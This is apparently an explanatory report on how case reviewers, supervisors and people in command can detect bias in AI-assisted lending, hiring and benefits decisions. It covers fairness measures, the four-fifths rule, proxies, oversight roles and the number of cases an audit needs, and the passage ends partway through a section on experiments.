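# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight for detecting bias in AI decisions

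## Bias in AI decisions and how it is measured

Banks, employers and government agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, who reaches an interview and whose benefit claim looks like fraud. These systems can treat people unfairly, so many organisations rely on a person to catch it when they do. That person may approve each decision before it takes effect (human-in-the-loop oversight) or watch a system that acts by itself and step in when something looks wrong (human-on-the-loop oversight). Whether either arrangement catches bias depends first on what counts as bias and what someone would have to examine to detect it.

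### From score to action

A bank that lends to households might train a model on past loans, each with the borrower's details and a record of whether the borrower repaid. That record is the outcome label, which the bank treats as the truth about the case. For each new applicant, the model computes a score that estimates the chance of repayment. If the bank sets a threshold of 0.75, the software recommends approving an applicant who scores 0.82 and refusing one who scores 0.74. When the software recommends approval, the resulting action is to pay out the loan, either automatically or after an employee agrees.

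People at the bank choose the threshold, and moving it in either direction has a drawback. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that a lower threshold raises both the share of good payers who get a loan and the share of defaulters who do. The labels are also incomplete, since the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

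### One person or a whole group

The law restricts unequal treatment based on certain attributes, known as protected characteristics. Hardt and colleagues list race, colour, religion, gender, disability and family status as examples.

Bias against a person means treating them differently from someone in a similar situation. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments with CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name, so the name explains any difference in how recruiters judge them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of Denmark's largest job portal, cites several such experiments. Recruiters preferred applicants with male names to those with female names, and applicants with white-sounding names got more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names.

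Outside an experiment, it is hard to decide which people are alike. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a fair system gives similar people similar chances of each outcome, using a numerical measure of how similar any two people are. Hardt and colleagues respond that a suitable measure is hard to find. Before applying the test, someone must decide, for example, whether a person who earned a given income from three short contracts is similar to a person who earned it from one steady job.

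Bias against a group shows up as unequal rates or unequal errors. A bank may approve women less often than men, or it may wrongly refuse a larger share of the women who would have repaid. Equal rates across groups do not guarantee that individuals are treated fairly. Hardt and colleagues describe a lender that accepts qualified applicants from one group and the same percentage of unqualified applicants from another, so good payers in the second group are still refused. This can happen without malice when the lender has too few past records for the second group to tell its good payers from its bad ones.

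### The disparity ratio and the four-fifths rule

The disparity ratio is one group's rate of an outcome divided by a comparison group's rate. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. If an employer shortlists 30 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men, the ratio for women compared with men is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 0.67.

The ratio can differ greatly depending on which outcome is used to calculate it. The same employer rejected 70 women and 55 men, so its rejection ratio is 1.27. A bank that approves 90 of 100 women and 98 of 100 men has an approval ratio of 0.92, which looks harmless, but it refuses women at five times the rate of men. In fraud review, being selected is itself the harm, so the worrying ratios are those above 1.

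The best-known test for favourable outcomes is the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning. The employer above, at 0.67, is below that threshold. The rule comes from 1978 guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, applied to hiring tests and other selection procedures. The wording in the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010) is much more cautious than the rule's reputation. Federal agencies will "generally" regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive made the applicant pool unusual.

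When the numbers are small, a single decision can change the ratio of selection rates considerably. If an employer shortlists 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.60. Shortlisting one more woman raises it to 0.80.

The rule is a convention, and a ratio below 0.80 proves nothing by itself. Kaya and Bogers call it a rule of thumb from US practice that may not carry over to the European Union. It has also lost official backing in the United States. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the EEOC's employee selection guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It argued that the guidelines exposed employers to liability for unequal results regardless of intent, and so pushed them towards racial discrimination. In December the EEOC approved a final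 rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The June opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims over unequal effects, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Researchers also still use the 0.80 line, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes as a general convention across fairness research.

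### The measures and their conflict

A disparity ratio of 1 is the same thing as *demographic parity*: each group receives the outcome at the same rate. In symbols, with Ŷ = 1 for approval and A for the group,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b).$$

*Conditional demographic parity* asks for equal rates only among people who share some relevant qualification. Suppose the job in the shortlisting example requires a lorry licence, which 50 of the women and 75 of the men hold, and the employer shortlists only licence holders. Then 30 of 50 qualified women and 45 of 75 qualified men are shortlisted. Both rates are 60 per cent, so the ratio between them rises from 0.67 to 1. Kaya and Bogers favour this measure because it fitted what job seekers, recruiters and companies told them in earlier interviews. However, the measure can hide bias if the condition is badly chosen. If the job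 involves no driving, the licence requirement itself needs investigating, and comparing only licence holders hides its effect.

*Equal error rates* take the outcome label into account. Each group should have the same rate of wrongful refusals among people who would repay (the false-negative rate) and the same rate of mistaken approvals among people who would default (the false-positive rate). Hardt and colleagues call the combined requirement "equalized odds" and offer a looser version, "equal opportunity", which applies only to people who would repay.

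These demands conflict whenever the groups differ in their base rate, the share of people in each who would repay. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. Here are four ways of lending to them.

| Lending policy | Approved (A / B) | Disparity ratio, B to A | Good payers refused (A / B) | Defaulters approved (A / B) | Approved people who repay (A / B) |
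|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 50 / 30 | 0.60 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Perfect foresight, adjusted to equal approvals | 40 / 40 | 1.00 | 20% / 0% | 0% / 14% | 100% / 75% |
| Realistic model, equal error rates | 50 / 38 | 0.76 | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 63% |
| Realistic model, equal repayment among the approved | 50 / 30 | 0.60 | 20% / 20% | 20% / 9% | 80% / 80% |

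A lender that predicts every default correctly still fails the four-fifths rule. To reach demographic parity, it must refuse ten applicants in group A who would repay and approve ten in group B who would default. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity mainly because it rules out even a perfect predictor, which they think one can hardly call discriminatory.

Equal error rates have a cost of their own. With errors of 20 per cent all round, an approval in group A means an 80 per cent chance of repayment, but in group B only 63 per cent. A bank that wants an approval to mean the same thing in both groups can have that, and then the error rates come apart. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which works with the same two base rates, gives the relation in one line:

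$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

Here *p* is the base rate, *PPV* the share of approved people who repay, and *FPR* and *FNR* the false-positive and false-negative rates. If *PPV* is 0.80 and *FNR* is 0.20 for both groups, the false-positive rate is 20 per cent for group A, whose base rate is 0.5, and just under 9 per cent for group B, whose base rate is 0.3. Tuning the model cannot remove this gap while *PPV* and *FNR* stay equal across the groups, unless the base rates are also equal or the model is perfect.

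The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant in the US courts will reoffend, made the conflict between fairness measures widely known. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) describe the dispute in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. The tool was designed to produce scores that were equally reliable for each group. A follow-up study found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk more often than black defendants. Both descriptions were accurate, but they used different measures of fairness.

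*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that no two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration (a given score meaning the same probability in each group) can hold together when base rates differ. Bargh and colleagues find one way to have both parity and equal error rates in that situation, but it is useless. In their invented mortgage example, 10 per cent of 2,000 younger applicants repay on time, as do 33 per cent of 6,000 more experienced ones. The bank's model selects 30 per cent of the good payers and 30 per cent of the defaulters in each group, which satisfies both measures but is no better than choosing applicants at random.

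Somebody therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice depends partly on how far they trust the labels. Error rates are only as accurate as the record of who repaid or reoffended. If police patrol one district more heavily, for example, they record more of its offences and make more arrests there. The district's base rate then looks higher regardless of what its residents did, and a model with equal error rates against the arrest record inherits the skew. Demographic parity needs no such record, which is why, as Bargh and colleagues note, many legal and professional frameworks rely on it. But an organisation that checks only for parity cannot tell whether it is refusing people who would repay. Bargh and colleagues advise checking whether base rates differ before relying on parity, which seems right, though that check also depends on the labels.

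Evening out the base rates in the data can still leave bias that the usual measures miss. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to even out the base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but a disparity of about 10 per cent remained when measured against data from audit studies.

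### Proxies

Keeping sex, race or nationality out of a model mostly fails to prevent bias, because other details carry the same information. These details are commonly called proxies, though Hardt and colleagues call them "redundant encodings". *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly found discrimination in systems that made no direct use of demographic data, and traces the first prediction of the problem to 1991.

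Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a career gap of more than a year and approves everyone else. If 40 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men have such a gap, the lender approves 60 women and 90 men, a ratio of 0.67. The lender never asked anyone's sex, and it treated men and women with such gaps the same way, so a search for similar applicants with different results would find none.

In September 2021, the Danish job portal stopped asking new job seekers for their age and gender, and removed names and photos from the search results that recruiters see. Its recommendation software scores how well the text of a CV matches the text of a job advertisement. Kaya and Bogers found that over 27 months, women appeared on the software's lists of 100 candidates at 0.64 times the rate of men, and among the top candidates at 0.70 times. They suspect that the software learned old patterns from the years when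 recruiters still saw names and photos. Some of the gap may arise because the comparison includes every CV online at the time, and men and women cluster in different occupations.

*The Pokémon Theorem* shows that when base rates differ, removing every trace of group membership, both overall and within each outcome class, also removes everything that made the data useful for prediction. Deleting the characteristic from the records also means that nobody can compute a disparity ratio. Kaya and Bogers had to infer the missing genders from first names, using about 600,000 names of people who had stated their gender. An employer can avoid this problem by hiding the characteristic from the people who select candidates and keeping it for the people who check the results.

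Hardt and colleagues prove that two systems can produce identical figures for group, prediction and outcome while working in ways that most people would judge very differently. For example, a career gap might predict missed payments in one lender's system but merely stand in for being a woman in another's. Even complete statistics cannot distinguish these cases, so someone has to look at how the lender uses the gap and why.

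An employee who signs off that lender's refusals one at a time sees a file with a fourteen-month gap and a rule that clearly applies to it. A colleague who reviews the year's totals sees 60 approvals in one group and 90 in the other, but not the individual applicants. This report considers which person, in which position, would notice the bias.

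## In the loop, on the loop, and the stages at which people review

The lender's employee who signs off refusals one at a time works in the loop. Whether the colleague who reads the year's totals is on the loop depends on what she can do about them. Both phrases came into AI policy from engineering and the debate on autonomous weapons, and they acquired several incompatible meanings in the process.

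### From undersea vehicles to AI policy

The loop was originally a control loop, in which a machine measures something, acts, measures the result and adjusts. A thermostat does this without help. Engineers who worked on remote-controlled machines used the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which a computer runs the loop while a person watches, gives occasional instructions and steps in when necessary. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how operators work with undersea vehicles at different degrees of automation, including semi-autonomous vehicles under human supervision.

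Their ten-step scale of automation became very influential, and a 2000 version already contains the distinction people now make between "in" and "on" the loop. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts on it. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that on the scale this is one more step up in machine authority, although the person's role in the decision changes in kind.

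The terms come from the debate on weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into three categories. With a human in the loop, the robot selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input. The report counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human makes no practical difference. It also cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported such weapons but thought oversight would fail if the operator rubber-stamped each attack.

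In April 2019 the terms entered European AI policy. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which are not binding, list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve oversight. A footnote in the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same day, gives the definitions:

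- Human-in-the-loop means that a person intervenes each time the system makes a decision. The footnote adds that this is often impossible or unwelcome.
- Human-on-the-loop is the capability to intervene while people design the system, and to monitor it in operation.
- Human-in-command is the capability to oversee the system's whole activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. That includes deciding not to use it, setting how much discretion staff have, and making sure that somebody can override it.

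The European version of "on the loop" is broader than the military one because it covers both design work and monitoring, which are quite different jobs. A manager who watches today's refusals can notice a problem, but the engineer who chose the threshold last spring may have left the company. It is clearer to keep "on the loop" for people who watch a live system and to treat design as a separate stage.

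Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, adopted the European terms and added human-out-of-the-loop for situations where people lack the knowledge or the speed to respond. They also extended the loop to cover a system's whole life, from development to deployment and beyond. Their main argument is that a human presence alone does not amount to control. They propose systems with variable autonomy, in which a person can take over some or all functions and hand them back as circumstances change. For example, a bank could switch one category of loans from automatic to manual approval when its figures look wrong.

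Definitions of "in the loop" differ. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reserves the term for constant, uninterrupted physical control, such as driving a car, which would exclude loan officers. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines it as requiring a human's approval before any action, which fits lending and hiring better. It recommends that arrangement for separate decisions with plenty of time between them, and supervision where people cannot decide fast enough or do not need to approve everything. Loans and job applications are separate decisions, and few must be decided within seconds, so when organisations take people out of the loop, volume and cost are more likely reasons than urgency.

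Machine-learning engineers use "human-in-the-loop" in another sense. Baum and Laux give the example of active learning, in which a system in training repeatedly selects the examples it is least certain about and a person labels them. The labels influence every later decision the model makes, but the person doesn't approve any of those decisions. A vendor who advertises a human in the loop may mean only this kind of labeling, so a buyer should ask what the person does.

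### Four tests for the two roles

In a human-in-the-loop (HITL) arrangement, a decision takes effect only after a person, the *case reviewer*, approves it. In a human-on-the-loop (HOTL) arrangement, the system acts on its own while a person, the *supervisor*, watches and can intervene. The two jobs differ in four ways.

| Question | Case reviewer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the action wait for the person? | Yes | No |
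| What does the person review? | One case | The stream of cases and its statistics |
| What can the person change? | The decision in that case | The system, for example its threshold, its scope or whether it runs |
| What does the person answer for? | That decision | The system's behaviour over time |

In HITL, unlike HOTL, the action waits for a person. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Without the case reviewer, no decision can come out. Without the supervisor, decisions still come out, but nobody can prevent or change them. A practical test is to imagine that the person goes on holiday and nobody covers. If decisions pile up, the person was in the loop, and if they keep going out, the person was on the loop at most.

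Whether people review single outputs or the system's behaviour over time determines what they can notice. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone halts or corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies the system's behaviour over days or weeks and redesigns or retrains it. Their example of systemic oversight is monitoring whether decisions are fair to groups. They add compliance oversight, in which someone enforces the law and the organisation's contracts. These three layers describe roles, and one employee may fill several.

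People overseeing a system may be able to correct an output, halt the process, pass a problem upwards or redesign the model. Gaube and colleagues list what someone needs to use that power: authority, skill, willingness, an understanding of the situation and coordination with others who share the job. The intervention also has to be feasible. A supervisor with a button that stops all benefit payments has formal power, but is unlikely to press it over a suspicious gap between two groups of claimants. A button that sends one category of claim to staff would be more useful.

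Organisations most easily fail the test of responsibility, because the nearest person is the easiest to name. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which an operator protects the technology by taking the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Methnani and colleagues want every result to be traceable to at least one person who knows about the responsibility and accepts it. Naming more people can make this harder. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. People ought to be responsible for what they have the power to change, so a case reviewer can answer for a careless approval but hardly for a threshold that somebody else set.

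A person in command ranks above both roles, reviews whether the system should exist in its present form, and can withdraw it. For example, a bank's credit director exercises command when she decides that software may approve small loans but not refuse them, even if she never reviews an application herself.

Small organisations often give both jobs to the same employee. A credit manager who signs refusals every morning and checks the approval rates once a month, for example, is reviewing her own decisions. Baum and Laux warn that this creates conflicts of interest and weakens critical distance, though it also brings familiarity with the process. They suggest putting an independent overseer at a higher level, or designing the software to show where the employee's judgements differ from an independent benchmark.

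### Hard cases

A case reviewer who spends ten seconds on each recommendation gets through 360 an hour. Baum and Laux would still place that person in the loop, because the decision cannot take effect without the reviewer's click, but they would not call the result oversight. Human Rights Watch took the opposite approach to weapons and reclassified supervision that was too thin to matter. Baum and Laux's approach is more useful for decisions about people, because if hasty review no longer counted as HITL, HITL would work by definition and nobody could ask how often it fails. Classifying a ten-second review as HITL does not settle whether it satisfies the law.

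If a payment goes out unless someone stops it within an hour, the arrangement is HOTL. It resembles approval with a deadline, but the payment does not need anyone's approval to go out. It is unusual for HOTL because the employee looks at single payments and can change only those. If 600 payments arrive each hour and staff can open 60, the other 540 go out unseen. Under mandatory approval, those 540 would sit in a queue and customers would complain about the delay, but customers do not complain when a payment goes out unchecked.

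Stopped payments also need separate statistics. Baum and Laux note that a person on the loop who intervenes becomes a necessary cause of that outcome. Staff who mostly stop payments to people with foreign names would add their own bias, which could go unnoticed in the combined statistics because most of the payments counted there are ones they never opened.

Suppose a benefits office's model holds suspicious claims for a case reviewer, while software pays the rest without waiting for anyone. Baum and Laux accept that one system can combine both kinds of oversight. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route.

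The referral is also a decision, however, and it takes effect before anyone has approved it. The claimant waits longer for the money and may have to answer questions. Suppose 2,000 claimants were born abroad and 8,000 were not, and the model refers 250 from each group. The case reviewers see equal numbers from both groups, although claimants born abroad were four times as likely to be referred. To catch this disparity, a supervisor has to monitor each group's referral rate.

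The Danish job portal has a similar division. Kaya and Bogers call its recruiters a good example of HITL, because they are involved from reading the job advertisement onwards and have final responsibility for whom the portal contacts. This description fits the contacting of candidates but not their ranking. Recruiters view an average of about 106 CVs per job, from a database of more than 180,000, and nobody approves the software's decision to leave a candidate off the recommended list. Recruiters may still find such a candidate, because they can search the database themselves, with or without looking at the recommendations.

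*An auditor who samples 2 per cent of decisions afterwards* is not in the loop, because the decisions have already taken effect. Baum and Laux count periodic review as a delayed form of HOTL if the reviewer can change how the system behaves from then on, by adjusting its settings or having it retrained. An auditor who can only send a report to managers who are free to ignore it does not meet that condition. The audit also protects few individuals directly, because the auditor never reads the decisions on 9,800 of every 10,000 applicants.

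The result changes if the organisation holds decisions back until someone has reviewed them. Baum and Laux class the release of decisions after a batch review as HOTL with a delay, which is hard to reconcile with their own rule that a mandatory sign-off puts the person in the loop. If a lender holds its refusal letters until a manager releases them on Friday, she is in the loop, but she can also compare the week's refusals of men and women before anyone receives a letter. This can delay letters by up to a week, which may be more acceptable for a credit card than for an emergency payment.

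An appeals officer is neither in the loop nor on the loop for the original refusal, which takes effect without waiting for the officer. The officer does not monitor the system and acts only when somebody complains. An organisation that cites its appeals process as its human in the loop has therefore left the first decision to the machine. The officer is in the loop for the revised decision, which cannot be made without one.

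### Before and after the output

People can intervene at three points. Before the AI produces an output, they choose what it predicts, which records it learns from and what it may do. After the output but before the decision takes effect, they can approve, stop or change the decision. After it takes effect, they can reverse it for the individual or change the system for the next applicant. Baum and Laux stress that elapsed time does not distinguish the last two points. A letter can still be corrected after waiting a week in the building, but it may be too late to correct a card payment after a second.

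The European Union's document calls oversight of the running system potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still prevent harm. That is hard to dispute for an individual loan applicant, but less convincing when the bias comes from the system's design. If a lender's model penalises career gaps, a case reviewer has to notice and correct the problem in each affected file, while someone who questions the rule before release has to get it changed only once. But nobody can foresee every problem before release. The Commission sensibly concludes that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

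Within a single review, it also matters whether the case reviewer forms a view before or after seeing the AI's output. Baum and Laux ask whether the reviewer could have reached the same judgement independently, since a check that depends on the system's own picture of the case protects less against the system's mistakes.

### What can go wrong at each stage, and who could notice

An organisation wants good hires or honest claims, but it has to set its system a target it can measure. The Danish portal does not learn whether the people its recruiters contact get the job. It trained its recommendation software on whether candidates responded positively or negatively. A response is a reasonable measure of interest but a poor measure of suitability. If women turned down messages about night work more often than men, software with this target could recommend fewer women for such jobs, including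 women who would have accepted. The person in command is best placed to catch a bad target, with help from experienced staff and the people the system will be used to assess. The Commission advises consulting those people throughout a system's life. The person in command should also give case reviewers a plain statement of what the target measures, what it stands in for and whom the difference could hurt, because without it they will read a high score as "suitable".

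The choice of data and labels determines whose experience the model learns from. Kaya and Bogers report that recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates during their study. About 15 per cent responded positively, 14 per cent negatively and 71 per cent not at all, so somebody has to decide how to label the candidates who did not respond. Candidates whom no recruiter contacted have no response on record, so any preference the recruiters have also affects the labels. People who label examples by hand can introduce their own stereotypes as well. Data staff can look for groups with few records and give the same example to several labellers to see whether they agree. They need to tell the testers which groups have few records, which labels are missing and how labellers settled doubtful cases.

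Testing before release can repeat the faults of the training data if the test records come from the same source. Averages can also hide a failure. A model that is right for 95 per cent of 900 applicants from one group and 75 per cent of 100 from another is right for 93 per cent overall. A tester who knows each applicant's group can detect this gap, and should preferably be someone who did not build the model. The assessment list that the High-Level Expert Group on AI issued in 2020 is a good prompt, but it lets developers assess their own work. The Commission asks for external auditability, especially where fundamental rights are at stake. The tester should give the supervisor the error rates for each group, as a baseline, and give case reviewers a list of the kinds of case the model handles badly.

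A pilot is the first chance to see what staff do with the output, and its results depend on where it runs. A pilot at a branch with few older customers provides little evidence about how the system treats older people. Staff who know that managers are watching may also check more carefully than they will a year later. Comparisons between cases decided with and without the software are unreliable if employees choose when to use it. At the Danish portal, recruiters decide for each job whether to consult the recommendations, often based on how difficult the job looks and its sector, so Kaya and Bogers call their comparison quasi-experimental. The pilot's manager can reduce this problem by assigning cases at random. The manager should also tell whoever decides on release which groups took part, how often staff overrode the software, and why.

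Once the system is live, a biased score and the case reviewer's own prejudice can both affect a decision. The reviewer can catch a wrong fact in the file, or a rule that makes no sense for this applicant. Correcting the file helps only that applicant, so Gaube and colleagues would have the reviewer also flag the problem to the people who can change the system. That requires a record of the AI's recommendation, the final decision and the reason, in a form that someone can count. Forty entries in a month reading "Refusal reversed, career gap was parental leave" would be evidence of a pattern that a single entry could not establish.

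Appeals depend on people complaining, and applicants with time, good command of the language and some knowledge of the rules are more likely to do so. A group that never appeals may therefore look content. Methnani and colleagues argue that people need more than an explanation of the system's output to challenge a decision properly, because the organisation has to show that the decision was both correct and permissible in its wider context. The appeals officer therefore needs the original file and the case reviewer's reasons. The officer also has to record the cause of each reversal and pass it on, or the fault will remain for everyone who did not appeal. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to order the retraining of a model.

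Systems need monitoring because they can become unfair without anyone changing them. If a large employer closes, and most of its staff were under thirty, a lender's fixed threshold may suddenly exclude many young applicants. The supervisor can notice this only if the right figures are available, they stand out, and the supervisor interprets them correctly. These are Gaube and colleagues' three conditions for successful monitoring. A supervisor who finds a gap has to report the groups affected, the period and the size of the change to someone with the authority to act. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the vendor.

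Retraining uses past decisions as training data. Methnani and colleagues warn that the continued use of a learning system can perpetuate and amplify the social biases in its data. If case reviewers reverse refusals more readily for men, and the lender trains the next model on the final decisions, the new model will reproduce that preference, and nothing in the training data will show that it came from the reviewers. Testers can catch this if the organisation treats the retrained model as a new release and repeats the group comparisons. They should give the supervisor the old and new figures side by side, and warn case reviewers that their knowledge of the old model's mistakes may no longer apply.

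The table assigns this work to roles. An organisation that relies on case reviewers alone leaves the supervisor's column empty, at every stage.

| Stage | Case reviewer | Supervisor | Human in command | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Describes cases the target would misjudge | Names the figures that would expose a bad target | Chooses the target, or decides against using AI | People whom the system will judge comment on the target |
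| Data and labels | Explains how staff made past decisions | Checks that the records allow comparison between groups | Approves the sources of data | Labellers record doubtful cases |
| Testing before release | Supplies difficult cases | Takes the error rates for each group as a baseline | Decides whether to start a pilot | An independent tester measures errors by group |
| Pilot | Records overrides and reasons | Compares groups and sites | Sets the conditions for stopping, and decides on release | The pilot's manager assigns cases at random |
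| Decision | Passes or overrides each case | Watches the stream, and can pause it | Sets how much discretion case reviewers have | Applicants correct wrong facts |
| Appeal | Supplies the reasons for the first decision | Compares rates of appeal and reversal between groups | Makes sure that reversals lead to repairs | The appeals officer reopens the case |
| Monitoring | Flags faults that recur | Investigates gaps and adjusts the system | Decides whether the system stays in use | An auditor samples past decisions |
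| Retraining | Learns where the new model is weak | Compares the old and new figures | Approves the new version | Developers and testers repeat the tests |

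## What one case can show and what only many cases can show

An organisation that has case reviewers but no supervisor may still hope that a reviewer will notice if the software is harder on one group than on another. For most gaps this hope is misplaced, however careful the reviewer is. The argument runs as follows:

1. Bias against a group is a difference between two rates, such as the shares of women and of men whom a lender refuses.
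2. Nobody can work out a rate without many cases, including the ones that went the other way.
3. A case reviewer sees few cases, and often only those that the software has flagged.
4. Case review alone therefore cannot establish bias against a group.

All the group measures in common use compare rates, so the argument depends on which cases a reviewer sees, and how many.

Suppose a lender's software approves loans automatically and sends only its proposed refusals to a case reviewer. Of every 1,000 applicants, 100 belong to a minority. The software proposes to refuse 15 of them and 90 of the other 900, so one in seven of the reviewer's 105 files comes from the minority. As with the benefits office's referrals, she can conclude nothing from this mix unless she knows who applied. She doesn't see the 895 approvals, which would show her this, but the lender could easily tell her the minority's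 share of applicants.

### How many cases a rate needs

A reviewer who sees every file, approvals included, still has to wait for enough of them. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases that an auditor needs:

$$n = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \cdot \frac{\sigma_1^2/p_1 + \sigma_2^2/(1-p_1)}{(\tau - U_{tol})^2}$$

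Here α is the risk of flagging a fair system as biased, and 1−β, the *power*, is the chance of detecting a real gap. These are usually set at 5 per cent and 80 per cent, which makes the two *z* values 1.96 and 0.84. The majority's share of the cases is *p*₁. Each σ² measures how much the outcome varies within a group, and for a refusal rate *r* it equals *r*(1−*r*). The gap is τ, and *U*<sub>tol</sub> is the largest gap the organisation will tolerate.

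The lender in the example refuses 10 per cent of the majority and 15 per cent of a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants. If it tolerates no gap at all, the sum is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot \frac{0.09/0.9 + 0.1275/0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 4{,}300.$$

About 430 of these applicants come from the minority. A case reviewer who sees 40 files a day needs over 100 working days to read all the applicants' files, while a supervisor whose screen covers 4,000 decisions a day needs about one day. Even then, the supervisor has a one-in-five chance of missing the gap.

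The result depends heavily on the size of the gap.

| Refusal rates (majority / minority) | Cases needed | Minority cases among them | Case reviewer, 40 a day | Supervisor, 4,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 12% | 22,700 | 2,270 | 567 days | 6 days |
| 10% / 15% | 4,300 | 430 | 108 days | 1 day |
| 10% / 20% | 1,330 | 133 | 33 days | Under a day |
| 10% / 30% | 430 | 43 | 11 days | Under a day |

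The argument is a matter of degree, since a reviewer who sees every file and keeps a tally could show in a little over two weeks that a lender refuses one group three times as often as another. Singh and colleagues warn that any such figure is a rough approximation, and the formula is least accurate when the groups are small.

Some reasonable choices increase the number of cases needed. A lender that tolerates a gap of two percentage points needs about 12,000 cases to test whether the real gap is larger. Comparing errors takes more cases than comparing refusals. In Singh and colleagues' example using US survey data on income, auditing the rate at which a model correctly identified positive cases took about 1.6 times as many cases. It also required outcome labels, which a lender does not have for the people it refused.

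An auditor who can choose which files to pull needs fewer of them. Singh and colleagues show that the best split of files between groups depends on how much the outcome varies in each group. For this lender, the auditor should take slightly more files from the minority than from the majority, which brings the total down to about 1,360. But 740 of those must come from the minority, so the lender has to wait until about 7,400 people have applied.

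A single file provides little evidence of bias. If the only possibilities are a fair model that refuses 10 per cent of minority applicants and a biased one that refuses 15 per cent, one refusal of a minority applicant is 1.5 times as likely under the biased model. One approval shifts the odds slightly the other way. After 100 minority applicants, 15 of them refused, the evidence favours the biased model by only about 3.4 to 1. After 430 with the same refusal rate, it favours the biased model by nearly 200 to 1.

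In a month of 20 working days, the reviewer sees about 80 minority applicants and should expect 12 refusals, compared with 8 under a fair model. But a fair model would also produce 12 or more in about one month out of ten. She would be right to wonder about 12 refusals, but it would be too early to accuse anyone of bias.

### What people notice without counting

People might still pick up a pattern without doing any arithmetic. Cordova (1992), in *Cognitive limitations and affirmative action*, tested this by showing some people wage data as totals and others the same data case by case. Opotow (1992), in *Affirmative Action and Social Justice*, reports that people in both conditions could recognise the pay gap between women and men, but only those who saw totals attributed it to sex discrimination. This failure differs slightly from the one in the argument, because the people who read single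 cases noticed the gap but did not conclude that discrimination caused it.

Detecting bias also depends on which comparisons a reader can make directly. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* describes an experiment with salaries in ten departments of an invented company. People easily spotted unfairness when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department. They found it harder to spot when the better-qualified sex earned more, but not by enough.

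A much larger set of experiments is more encouraging about case reviewers, up to a point. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) showed each participant 256 decisions about pay rises by an invented panel, one at a time, with the employee's photo, name and three performance scores. Equal numbers of women and men deserved a rise. In one version, the panel gave rises to 75 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women. Participants then rated the panel on a scale from 0 (biased in favour of women) to 4 (biased in favour of men), with 2 meaning no bias. The average rating was 3.0, which shows that they had noticed the bias in favour of men.

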